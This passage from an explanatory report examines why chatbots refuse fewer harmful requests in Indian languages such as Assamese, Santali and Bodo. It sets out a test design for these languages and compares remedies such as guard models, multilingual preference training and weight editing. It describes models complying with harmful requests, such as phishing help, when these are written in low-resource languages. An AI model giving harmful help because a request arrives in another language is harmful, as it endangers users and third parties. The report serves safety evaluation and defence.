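| Marathi | 40.7 | 10.4 | 48.9 |
| Assamese | 29.9 | 10.2 | 59.9 |
| Gujarati | 22.0 | 22.0 | 56.0 |
| Kannada | 21.4 | 21.1 | 57.5 |

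Harmful answers were about twice as common in Assamese as in English. The gap is 5.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of at most about 4 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But nobody labeled the answers by hand, and a labeling error rate only a few points higher in Assamese than in English could produce the same gap.

Assamese did much better than Gujarati and Kannada, which both have far more digital text. The paper's explanation, that safety weakens as a language gets farther from English, doesn't account for the gap between Assamese and Gujarati, since both are Indo-Aryan.

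Most of the Assamese answers were neither refusals nor harmful. Some answers of this kind were off-topic, such as a Kannada reply that described Karnataka's silk and sandalwood in response to a request for help with phishing. Shukla and colleagues found that 56% of answers in English and 50% in Hindi were also neither refusals nor harmful. These figures contradict their description of the English share as much smaller and their view that the problem is specific to Indian languages. The prompts are a more likely cause, because half of them came from a test made for models that also process images. Shukla and colleagues report that these prompts mostly led to hallucinated or misaligned answers.

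### Obstacles to adding a language

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri say they chose IndicJR's languages for their number of speakers and for variety in scripts and language families. Yet all twelve are Indo-Aryan or Dravidian. Santali is the only Austroasiatic scheduled language, and Manipuri and Bodo are the only Tibeto-Burman ones, so including any of them would have added a family. These three have relatively few speakers, but Assamese and Maithili, which were also left out, have more than 13 million each in India. Practical obstacles to adding languages such as Santali probably influenced the choice as well.

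Safety testers first have to translate the requests. IndicTrans2, the translation model by Gala and colleagues, covers all 22 scheduled languages, but many testers use Google Translate. In 2023 Google Translate still lacked Bodo, Kashmiri and Santali, so benchmarks that relied on it that year had to leave those languages out.

A translation program may also handle a language poorly. IndicTrans2, for example, was trained on far less Santali than Sanskrit. *Towards Santali Linguistic Inclusion* (2024) describes a separate translation model trained only on the Bible, and warns that the model is no use for everyday translation because its training data includes no conversation. *AdiBhashaa* (2025) offers 20,000 Hindi–Santali pairs drawn from education, news, health messages and government information, topics closer to what people ask chatbots about. Even these texts may lack the words needed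 to translate a request about malware or identity fraud.

Translating with a general language model creates another problem, because its safety training may stop it from translating harmful text. Al Sahili and colleagues had to repair 978 of the 6,820 translations (14%) in two of their sets after those translations failed automatic checks. In a pilot, such failures included apparent refusals, missing text and formatting errors. After repeated attempts, only four translations remained unusable, three of them in Bengali. In a further check, 1.2% of the translations examined were still in English even though they had passed. If a translator fails mainly on the most dangerous requests and the tester drops those, the Santali test will be milder than the English one.

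The tester must also choose a script. Of the five languages without either kind of test, only Bodo has a single main script. Santali is written in both Ol Chiki and Latin letters, and its translation project had to discard Wikipedia text in Ol Chiki because nobody on the team could convert it to Latin letters. Testing both scripts doubles the number of answers to label, and some reviewers may be able to read only one. Testing a single script would be risky because IndicJR's results differ widely between native script and romanised text.

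Next, the tester needs people to check the translations. *IndicSafe* relied on 18 native speakers and reviewers for its twelve languages, an average of 1.5 per language. Reviewers usually compare a translation with its English original, but some Santali reviewers may need a Bengali version instead, as some of IndicTrans2's translators did. Translating the original into Bengali can introduce errors.

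Someone also has to label the chatbot's answers. GPT-4o's agreement with human annotators varied between the languages in *IndicSafe*, and it could well be lower in Santali. *IndicJR* avoids a judge model by searching for phrases that signal a refusal, but a Santali speaker would have to compile and check the list.

Developers have little reason to solve these problems for a language they don't claim to support. Bhatia and Vashistha write that testing takes a lot of time and money, and that developers often settle for general multilingual tests, such as translated exam questions. A chatbot accepts Santali text even if its developer has never tested the language or listed it as supported.

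### Two predictions for Santali and Bodo

If Santali and Bodo resemble other languages with little digital text, a chatbot will probably refuse few harmful requests in them. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, complied with about nine in ten harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik. It is less clear what a Santali speaker would get instead of a refusal.

A chatbot asked for harmful advice in Santali might give a usable answer, which is the more worrying prediction, or it might handle the language so badly that its answers help nobody. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4.1 with extra training on Kashmiri text that failed to refuse harmful requests in Kashmiri, but often answered even harmless ones incoherently.

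The refusal rate would be low under both predictions, so it can't distinguish between them. The tester also has to measure how often the chatbot gives usable help with harmful requests and with harmless ones. The next table shows the pattern to expect under each prediction, along with two other possible outcomes.

| What the chatbot does in Santali | Harmful requests refused | Usable help with harmful requests | Usable help with harmless requests |
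|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones | many | few | many |
| Answers nearly everything fluently | few | many | many |
| Writes incoherent answers | few | few | few |
| Declines nearly everything | many | few | few |

A fluent Santali speaker should decide which answers are usable, because a judge model that is weak in Santali might classify fluent nonsense as advice or fail to detect real advice.

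A chatbot that writes Santali badly can still give harmful advice if it understands a Santali request and answers in English. In the joint test by government institutes, one model mostly answered Telugu requests in English. The tester should therefore record the language of each answer and ask the chatbot to explain in English what some of the requests mean. If it usually explains them correctly but answers in broken Santali, it has trouble writing the language rather than understanding it, and someone who reads English could still get harmful advice from it.

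If a chatbot's answers in a language are mostly too incoherent to cause harm, improving its general ability could make them harmful. Suppose a chatbot refuses 10% of harmful requests in Santali, and 10% of its answers to the rest give usable harmful help. Its unsafe-response rate is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. If the next version writes much better Santali and the usable share rises to 70%, but it refuses no more often, the rate becomes 63%. To keep the rate at 9%, the new version would have to refuse about 87% of harmful requests.

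This could happen soon, because the corpus that NVIDIA and AI4Bharat released in October 2026 gives developers far more Santali and Bodo text to train on. If a model's unsafe-response rate is low because its responses are incoherent, that is therefore a reason to retest each new version.

### A minimal test for one language

A useful first test of Santali could use fewer requests than *IndicSafe*, with 200 harmful and 200 harmless ones, each in Santali and English. Half of the harmless requests should be ordinary questions, to test whether the chatbot can use Santali at all. The other half, such as a question about how to recognise a scam, should resemble harmful requests, to test whether the chatbot refuses just because of alarming words.

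Two Santali speakers would translate the requests, and two others would check that each one sounds natural and keeps its original intent. The checkers should write down in Bengali or Hindi what each Santali request means, without seeing the original. Comparing their descriptions with the original would expose mistranslations like MultiJail's of hot-wiring. The translators could then write another 50 requests about local harms. The tester should report results for these requests separately, because they may be harder or easier to refuse than the translated ones.

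Both checkers would label every answer as a refusal, usable harmful help, harmless help or a failed answer, and a third speaker would settle disagreements. Each request is given in two languages, so each chatbot produces 800 answers. At two minutes per label, the checkers would together need about 53 hours per chatbot. This is little enough work that the study would not need a judge model, and researchers could later use the labels to test how well such a model works in Santali.

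The next table shows the expected sampling error for one chatbot.

| Measurement | Number of requests | Assumed true value | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe-response rate | 200 harmful | 20% | 5.5 points |
| Refusal rate | 200 harmful | 50% | 6.9 points |
| Over-refusal rate | 200 harmless | 7% | 3.5 points |
| Gap in unsafe responses between Santali and English | 200 matched pairs | 15 points | 5.8 points |

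The last row assumes that 35 requests draw harmful answers only in Santali and 5 only in English. In general, if b requests fail only in Santali and c only in English, out of n pairs, the margin is

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

If a fifth of the requests have different outcomes in the two languages, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a 9-point gap. It would easily detect gaps as large as those reported for Bashkir and Tajik, but could miss one as small as Shukla and colleagues found in Assamese.

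Translation errors add to this uncertainty. If a tenth of the harmful requests became harmless in translation, a true unsafe-response rate of 20% would appear as 18%, a small error compared with the sampling margin. If 40% of the requests lost their harmful intent, the measured rate would be 12%. Labeling errors can instead raise the measured rate. Annotators who correctly label 95% of both safe and unsafe answers would report 23% instead of 20%.

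For a language with two scripts, the tester could transliterate the 200 harmful requests into the second script and run them again. This would show whether refusal depends on the script, and it would require no new translations.

### Projects that could fill the gap

*Inspect India Evals*, published in July 2026, provides free software for running such tests. The software is built on a platform from the UK's AI Safety Institute, and its refusal module has 50 harmful prompts, each available in English, Hindi, Tamil, Telugu and Bengali. Some concern communal violence or fake payment requests.

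The first results say little about refusal in any of these languages. All five openly available models scored 100%, but each had to answer only five prompts. A model that refuses just 55% of harmful requests would refuse five out of five about 5% of the time:

0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05

There are also only five prompts for the five languages. The paper describes the run as a pilot and recommends at least 50 samples per task. Its introduction describes the risk that a chatbot might refuse a request for weapon-building instructions in English and then answer it in Assamese, but the refusal module doesn't include Assamese.

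Government institutes have also tested models jointly, but the scheduled language in their test, Telugu, already has several other refusal tests. They had a native speaker check the automated judge's labels, which would suit Santali better than using an automated judge alone.

During the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Bhatia and Vashistha urged the Indian government to support tests written in Indian languages and to give developers incentives to use them. They cite tests that Microsoft Research and Karya developed in local languages with help from health workers. They also want language experts and affected communities to be paid fairly for such work. Fair pay would matter especially for Santali and Bodo, where a test depends on a few people with the right skills.

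Much of the newer specialised work still covers languages that already have several tests. *BanglaShield* compares native, romanised and mixed Bengali, *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* varies the formality of Bengali requests, and *Pak3H* adapts an English safety collection to Urdu. For Santali, *AdiBhashaa* begins work on the translation tools a safety test would need, but it doesn't test safety.

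## Ways to narrow the gap

A company whose chatbot answers harmful requests in Konkani can translate each request into English and screen the translation, run a separate classifier alongside the chatbot, train the chatbot to refuse more reliably, or adjust its weights or activations directly.

### Translating requests and screening the English

*X-Guard* (2025) describes a typical design for a multilingual safety filter. One program detects the language of a request, another translates it if it isn't in English, and a classifier labels the English text safe or unsafe. The chatbot's operator can then block unsafe requests before they reach the chatbot.

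Screening in English avoids all three proposed causes of weak refusal, because English has plenty of text and safety data and suits most tokenizers. But the result now depends on the translator. If it preserves the harmful intent of a share t of the harmful requests, and the classifier catches a share s of those, then

share caught = t × s

Suppose the screen catches 90% of harmful requests when translation preserves their intent. If the translator preserves the intent of 95% of harmful Hindi requests but only 60% of Santali ones, the screen would catch about 86% of the Hindi requests and 54% of the Santali ones.

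In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), translating text before classifying it detected toxicity better in 13 of 16 languages than using original-language classifiers whose training data differed from the test data. The benefit was larger in languages with more resources and better machine translation, so the method probably helps least in languages such as Santali and Bodo.

Translating messages before screening them can't help if the translator doesn't support the language. The company must either block every message in that language or let them all through unscreened. A general language model may know the language but refuse to translate harmful text. *Translate, then Detect* found that training such models specifically for translation reduced these refusals but could make toxicity detection less accurate in low-resource languages.

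Romanised text causes problems before translation, since the language detector may not recognise Konkani in Latin letters. Text that mixes languages is also hard to translate. X-Guard translates some mixed-language requests piece by piece, but a Hinglish sentence may switch languages several times within a clause.

Running the programs one after another also delays every message, and X-Guard's classifier adds to the delay by writing out its reasoning before it gives a label. Screening the chatbot's answers adds more, because the translator can't start until it has at least a full sentence.

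A model can lose meaning even when it supports the language and the text is in its native script. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) had five language models label Urdu posts as hateful, offensive or normal, first in Urdu script and then in English translation. The label changed for 15.9% of posts with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 31.6% with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Between 2.4% and 9.9% of posts were labeled normal in Urdu but hateful or offensive in English. The team did not compare these changes with the correct labels, so the results don't show which language's labels were more often right.

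On 125 of the posts, translating with Google Translate changed 12% to 15% of labels, while a small open translation model changed 19% to 25%. The two translations of a post got the same label only 77% to 86% of the time, so a company that switched translators might block a noticeably different set of messages.

### CultureGuard and IndicGuard

A guard model is a classifier that processes both user requests and the chatbot's answers in their original language. It addresses the shortage of safety data outside English only for the classifier and leaves the chatbot's own refusal behavior unchanged.

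Its developers usually report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful items that it flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall deserves separate attention. *SingGuard* (2026) found that several guard models had high precision in other languages because they flagged few requests, so they missed many harmful ones. Broad language coverage doesn't guarantee good performance either. PolyGuard covers 17 languages and Qwen3Guard covers 119, but *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) points out that both rely heavily on machine-translated English data.

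In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA tried to make translated safety data fit each culture better. They had a language model replace culture-specific references in English data with local ones, then used Google Translate to translate the results into eight languages, of which Hindi is the only Indian one. To catch bad translations, they translated each item back into English and dropped it if its safety label had changed. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the finished set of 386,661 items, using eight high-end graphics processors.

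Most of the improvement came from adding languages. An earlier English-only guard model averaged 64.2 out of 100 across several multilingual tests. Training on plain translations raised the average to 81.7, cultural adaptation to 82.8, and extra adversarial examples and filtering to 84.2. Cultural adaptation may help more in real use than in these tests, because many of the test items were translated from English and contained few local harms.

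Bramhecha and colleagues released IndicGuard in June 2026. They used Google Translate to put CultureGuard's data into ten Indian languages, then trained Google's Gemma-3-4B on the translations and on English data, using only two older graphics processors. The model takes a request, with or without the chatbot's answer, and labels each as safe or unsafe.

The table shows F1 scores, multiplied by 100. The last six languages were absent from IndicGuard's training data. A dash marks a score the paper doesn't report.

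| Language | IndicGuard, requests | IndicGuard, answers | CultureGuard, requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.1 | 89.4 | 86.0 |
| Hindi | 88.7 | 89.0 | 83.1 |
| Gujarati | 88.6 | 87.9 | 81.8 |
| Marathi | 88.6 | 88.7 | 82.8 |
| Telugu | 88.1 | 88.1 | 81.3 |
| Punjabi | 88.0 | 88.4 | 80.5 |
| Kannada | 88.0 | 88.2 | 81.6 |
| Bengali | 87.8 | 88.6 | 82.5 |
| Malayalam | 87.4 | 88.4 | 78.9 |
| Urdu | 87.4 | 88.3 | 80.2 |
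| Tamil | 87.2 | 88.2 | 81.8 |
| Nepali | 83.9 | 84.3 | – |
| Assamese | 82.9 | 84.1 | – |
| Maithili | 80.6 | 82.8 | – |
| Sanskrit | 79.1 | 81.6 | – |
| Dogri | 76.9 | 80.5 | – |
| Konkani | 75.3 | 78.1 | – |

The table omits CultureGuard's scores for answers because the paper's column for them is identical to its column for a smaller test, probably by mistake.

On requests, IndicGuard leads CultureGuard by 5.6 points in Hindi, although both were trained on Hindi. Its average lead is 6.6 points in the other nine Indian languages, which CultureGuard's training data lacked. Training in those nine languages may account for only about one point of that 6.6-point lead. The rest could come from the different base model or from a closer match between IndicGuard's training and test data, which the same team prepared in the same way.

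IndicGuard was trained and tested on machine translations, so it may have learned patterns in Google Translate's output along with the signs of harm. Its scores may therefore overstate how well it classifies requests that native speakers write themselves.

Bramhecha and colleagues describe the loss in the six additional languages as about 4 to 8%. The score averages 88.0 for requests in the training languages. It is 4 to 7 points lower in Nepali, Assamese and Maithili, but 9 points lower in Sanskrit, 11 in Dogri and 13 in Konkani. The fine-tuning data did not include these six languages, but Google may well have included them in Gemma's pretraining. All six are also Indo-Aryan and use the Devanagari or Bengali script, both of which were in the fine-tuning data. The results are weak evidence about Santali, which differs from the training languages in both family and script.

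The full model's performance is also unclear. Another table lists an average of 84.6 on requests, instead of 88.0, for what appears to be the same model. A version trained without the cultural and adversarial examples scores 85.8 in a matching table, so the paper's claim that each kind of data improved the model is doubtful.

The paper's most surprising result is that IndicGuard reportedly flagged none of the safe requests in XSTest. The paper doesn't mention translating this English test set, so the result probably applies only to English. The reported percentages also add up only if the team counted 449 of the 450 requests as unsafe, which means the 0% rate was calculated from a single safe request. XSTest actually has 250 safe requests and 200 unsafe ones. IndicGuard flagged 263 requests in total, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 63 safe ones, or 25%.

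False alarms matter because most messages are harmless. If a test has equal numbers of safe and unsafe items and a guard model misclassifies both equally often, an F1 of 88 means it gets 12% of each wrong. At those error rates, if 100 of 10,000 messages to a chatbot were harmful, the guard model would catch 88 of them and also block 1,188 harmless ones.

A classifier can also use the chatbot's own activations. *OMNIGUARD* (2025) trained one on a late layer of Llama-3.3-70B, using 2,800 English examples translated into 52 languages. This approach avoids running a second large model, but it requires access to the chatbot's weights and a new classifier for each chatbot. Balani and Panda's results for Telugu suggest that such classifiers may struggle when harmless requests closely resemble harmful ones.

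### Preference training across languages

The MSafeTemp experiments showed that adding safety data in more languages can greatly reduce harmful answers. Newer methods try to get more out of a small amount of translated data by using the model's behavior in English as a guide.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, began by measuring how strongly a model prefers a safe reply to a harmful one:

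reward gap = average log-probability per token of the safe reply − average log-probability per token of the harmful reply

For Llama-3.1-8B, the reward gap was 1.58 in English and 0.04 in Bengali. In English, a typical token in the safe reply was therefore about 4.9 times (e¹·⁵⁸) as probable as one in the harmful reply, but in Bengali it was only 1.04 times as probable.

For each example, MPO trains the model to bring the reward gap between the safe and harmful replies in other languages closer to the gap in English. A second part of the training objective keeps the model's internal representations of English close to those of the original model. The team used 100 English examples, each with a safe and a harmful reply, and translated them into six languages, including Bengali.

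The next table shows the percentage of harmful or off-topic answers from Llama-3.1-8B after different kinds of training on this data. AdvBench-X is a translation of AdvBench.

| Training | MultiJail, English | MultiJail, Bengali | AdvBench-X, Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 14.6 | 49.5 | 40.1 |
| Supervised training | 12.7 | 31.8 | 18.2 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 6.4 | 22.9 | 8.8 |
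| MPO | 2.2 | 12.4 | 7.1 |

On MultiJail, MPO cut the difference in failure rates between Bengali and English from 35 percentage points to 10. Off-topic answers count as failures here, so some of the improvement may come from fewer off-topic answers. The effect also depends on the model. For Gemma-2-9B, the Bengali failure rate fell only from 20.3% to 16.5%, or 12 fewer failures in 315 requests.

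MPO did little damage to Llama's other abilities. Llama's average score across the six languages rose from 4.8 to 4.9 out of 10 on a conversation test and from 40% to 45% on mathematics problems, and fell by less than a point on a knowledge test. But Zhao and colleagues did not report how often the trained models refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and a model that had become too cautious could still do well on all three tests.

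*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) mainly trains the parts of the network that several languages share when the model handles harmful requests. This training lowered Llama-3.1-8B's Bengali failure rate on MultiJail to 10.8%. The model failed five fewer times than with MPO, a difference too small to show that the newer method is better.

Both methods need safe and harmful replies in every language. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* avoids this requirement by using the model as its own teacher. One copy receives a harmful request in both English and Bengali, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. The other copy receives only the Bengali request and learns to predict the same words as the first. The developer needs translated requests but no written replies, which would save work in Santali or Bodo. The paper reports better average safety than rival methods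 achieve.

The approach can work only if the model writes the language well enough for its output to be useful in training. In Swahili, Qwen3-8B failed on 95% of the MultiJail requests before any extra training, and standard supervised and preference training on other languages, including Bengali, left that rate almost unchanged. Invalid answers count as failures, so much of the 95% may reflect poor Swahili. A model that writes equally poor Santali would need training on more Santali text before the approach could work.

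All of these methods mainly address the lack of safety data outside English. Their success in Bengali doesn't prove that this lack caused the original gap, because extra training can also compensate for weak representations of the language.

### Editing weights or activations

Soteria changes a model's weights without the usual safety training. It looks for the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that matter most when the model works in a given language. It then estimates which of their weights promote harmful answers and adjusts about 3% of the model's weights.

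*Soteria* gives results for four scheduled languages. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on MultiJail before and after applying the version that makes the same adjustment for all languages.

| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Tamil | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43 → 26 | 54 → 22 | 34 → 32 | 52 → 22 | 30 → 16 |
| Qwen2-7B | 35 → 25 | 37 → 20 | 14 → 11 | 47 → 34 | 30 → 28 |
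| Mistral-7B | 35 → 12 | 27 → 18 | 20 → 2 | 10 → 4 | 5 → 2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 21 → 4 | 35 → 20 | 16 → 15 | 26 → 22 | 23 → 21 |

Every rate fell, but the gap between English and other languages sometimes grew. Phi's gap in Tamil widened from 5 points to 18 because its English rate fell much more than its Tamil rate. A developer would need to report both the Tamil rate and the gap to show that Tamil speakers were slightly better off but further behind English speakers.

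On the team's own test set, Phi's rate of harmful answers rose from 14% to 17% in Bengali and from 12% to 18% in Telugu, although the paper says the method consistently reduced them. The models' scores on two general multiple-choice tests hardly changed, but the paper doesn't report over-refusal.

Results from different papers are also hard to compare because their starting failure rates differ. Llama-3.1-8B failed on 43% of the English MultiJail requests in *Soteria* but on 15% in *MPO*, even though *MPO* also counted off-topic answers as failures.

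*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) describes a method that edits a model's weights without training. On Llama-3.2-1B, it reduced unsafe answers in Bengali from 179 to 144 out of 313, compared with 152 for MPO. After the edit, 46% of the Bengali answers were still unsafe, while none of the English answers were.

A developer can also strengthen the model's signal of harm or refusal as it answers, without changing the weights. This turned most of Sarvam-30B's harmful answers in Indian languages into refusals, but was much less effective in Bashkir and Tajik. The calculation itself takes little computing power. The main weakness of such methods, according to *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, is that they often work less well on requests unlike those used to develop them. They also depend on the model detecting some sign of harm.

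### Comparing the remedies

The table separates evidence about chatbots' answers from evidence about a classifier's labels.

| Remedy | What goes in and what comes out | Main cost | Cause it addresses | Evidence in Indian languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation and screening | A request goes in, and a safety label for its English translation comes out | Delay and translation errors | Avoids all three if the translation is good | Classification only: hate-speech labels in Urdu |
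| Guard model | A request or answer goes in, and a safety label comes out | A second model for every message, and false alarms | English-only safety data, but only in the classifier | Classification only: IndicGuard in 16 languages |
| Multilingual preference training | Translated requests and usually replies go in, and a retrained chatbot comes out | Translation, computing time and possible over-refusal | English-only safety data | Chatbot answers: MPO and similar methods in Bengali |
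| Weight editing | A model's weights go in, and a modified chatbot comes out | Access to the weights, and uneven results | None directly | Chatbot answers: Soteria in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu |
| Strengthening harm or refusal signals | A vector goes into the activations, and more refusals come out | Access to the weights, and weak results in some languages | None directly | Chatbot answers: Sarvam-30B in five languages |

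A company can combine these remedies. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 12% of harmful Bengali requests after preference training, and a guard model catches 88% of those answers. If the guard model's misses are unrelated to the chatbot's, the combined unsafe-response rate is

0.12 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.014, or about 1.4%

The real rate would probably be higher, because a request with unusual spelling or a local term for a harm could get past both the chatbot and the guard model. False alarms also add up, so if the chatbot refuses 7% of harmless requests and the guard model blocks 12% of the rest, about 18% of harmless requests go unanswered. Testing the chatbot and guard model together on harmful and harmless requests in each language would give the actual rates.
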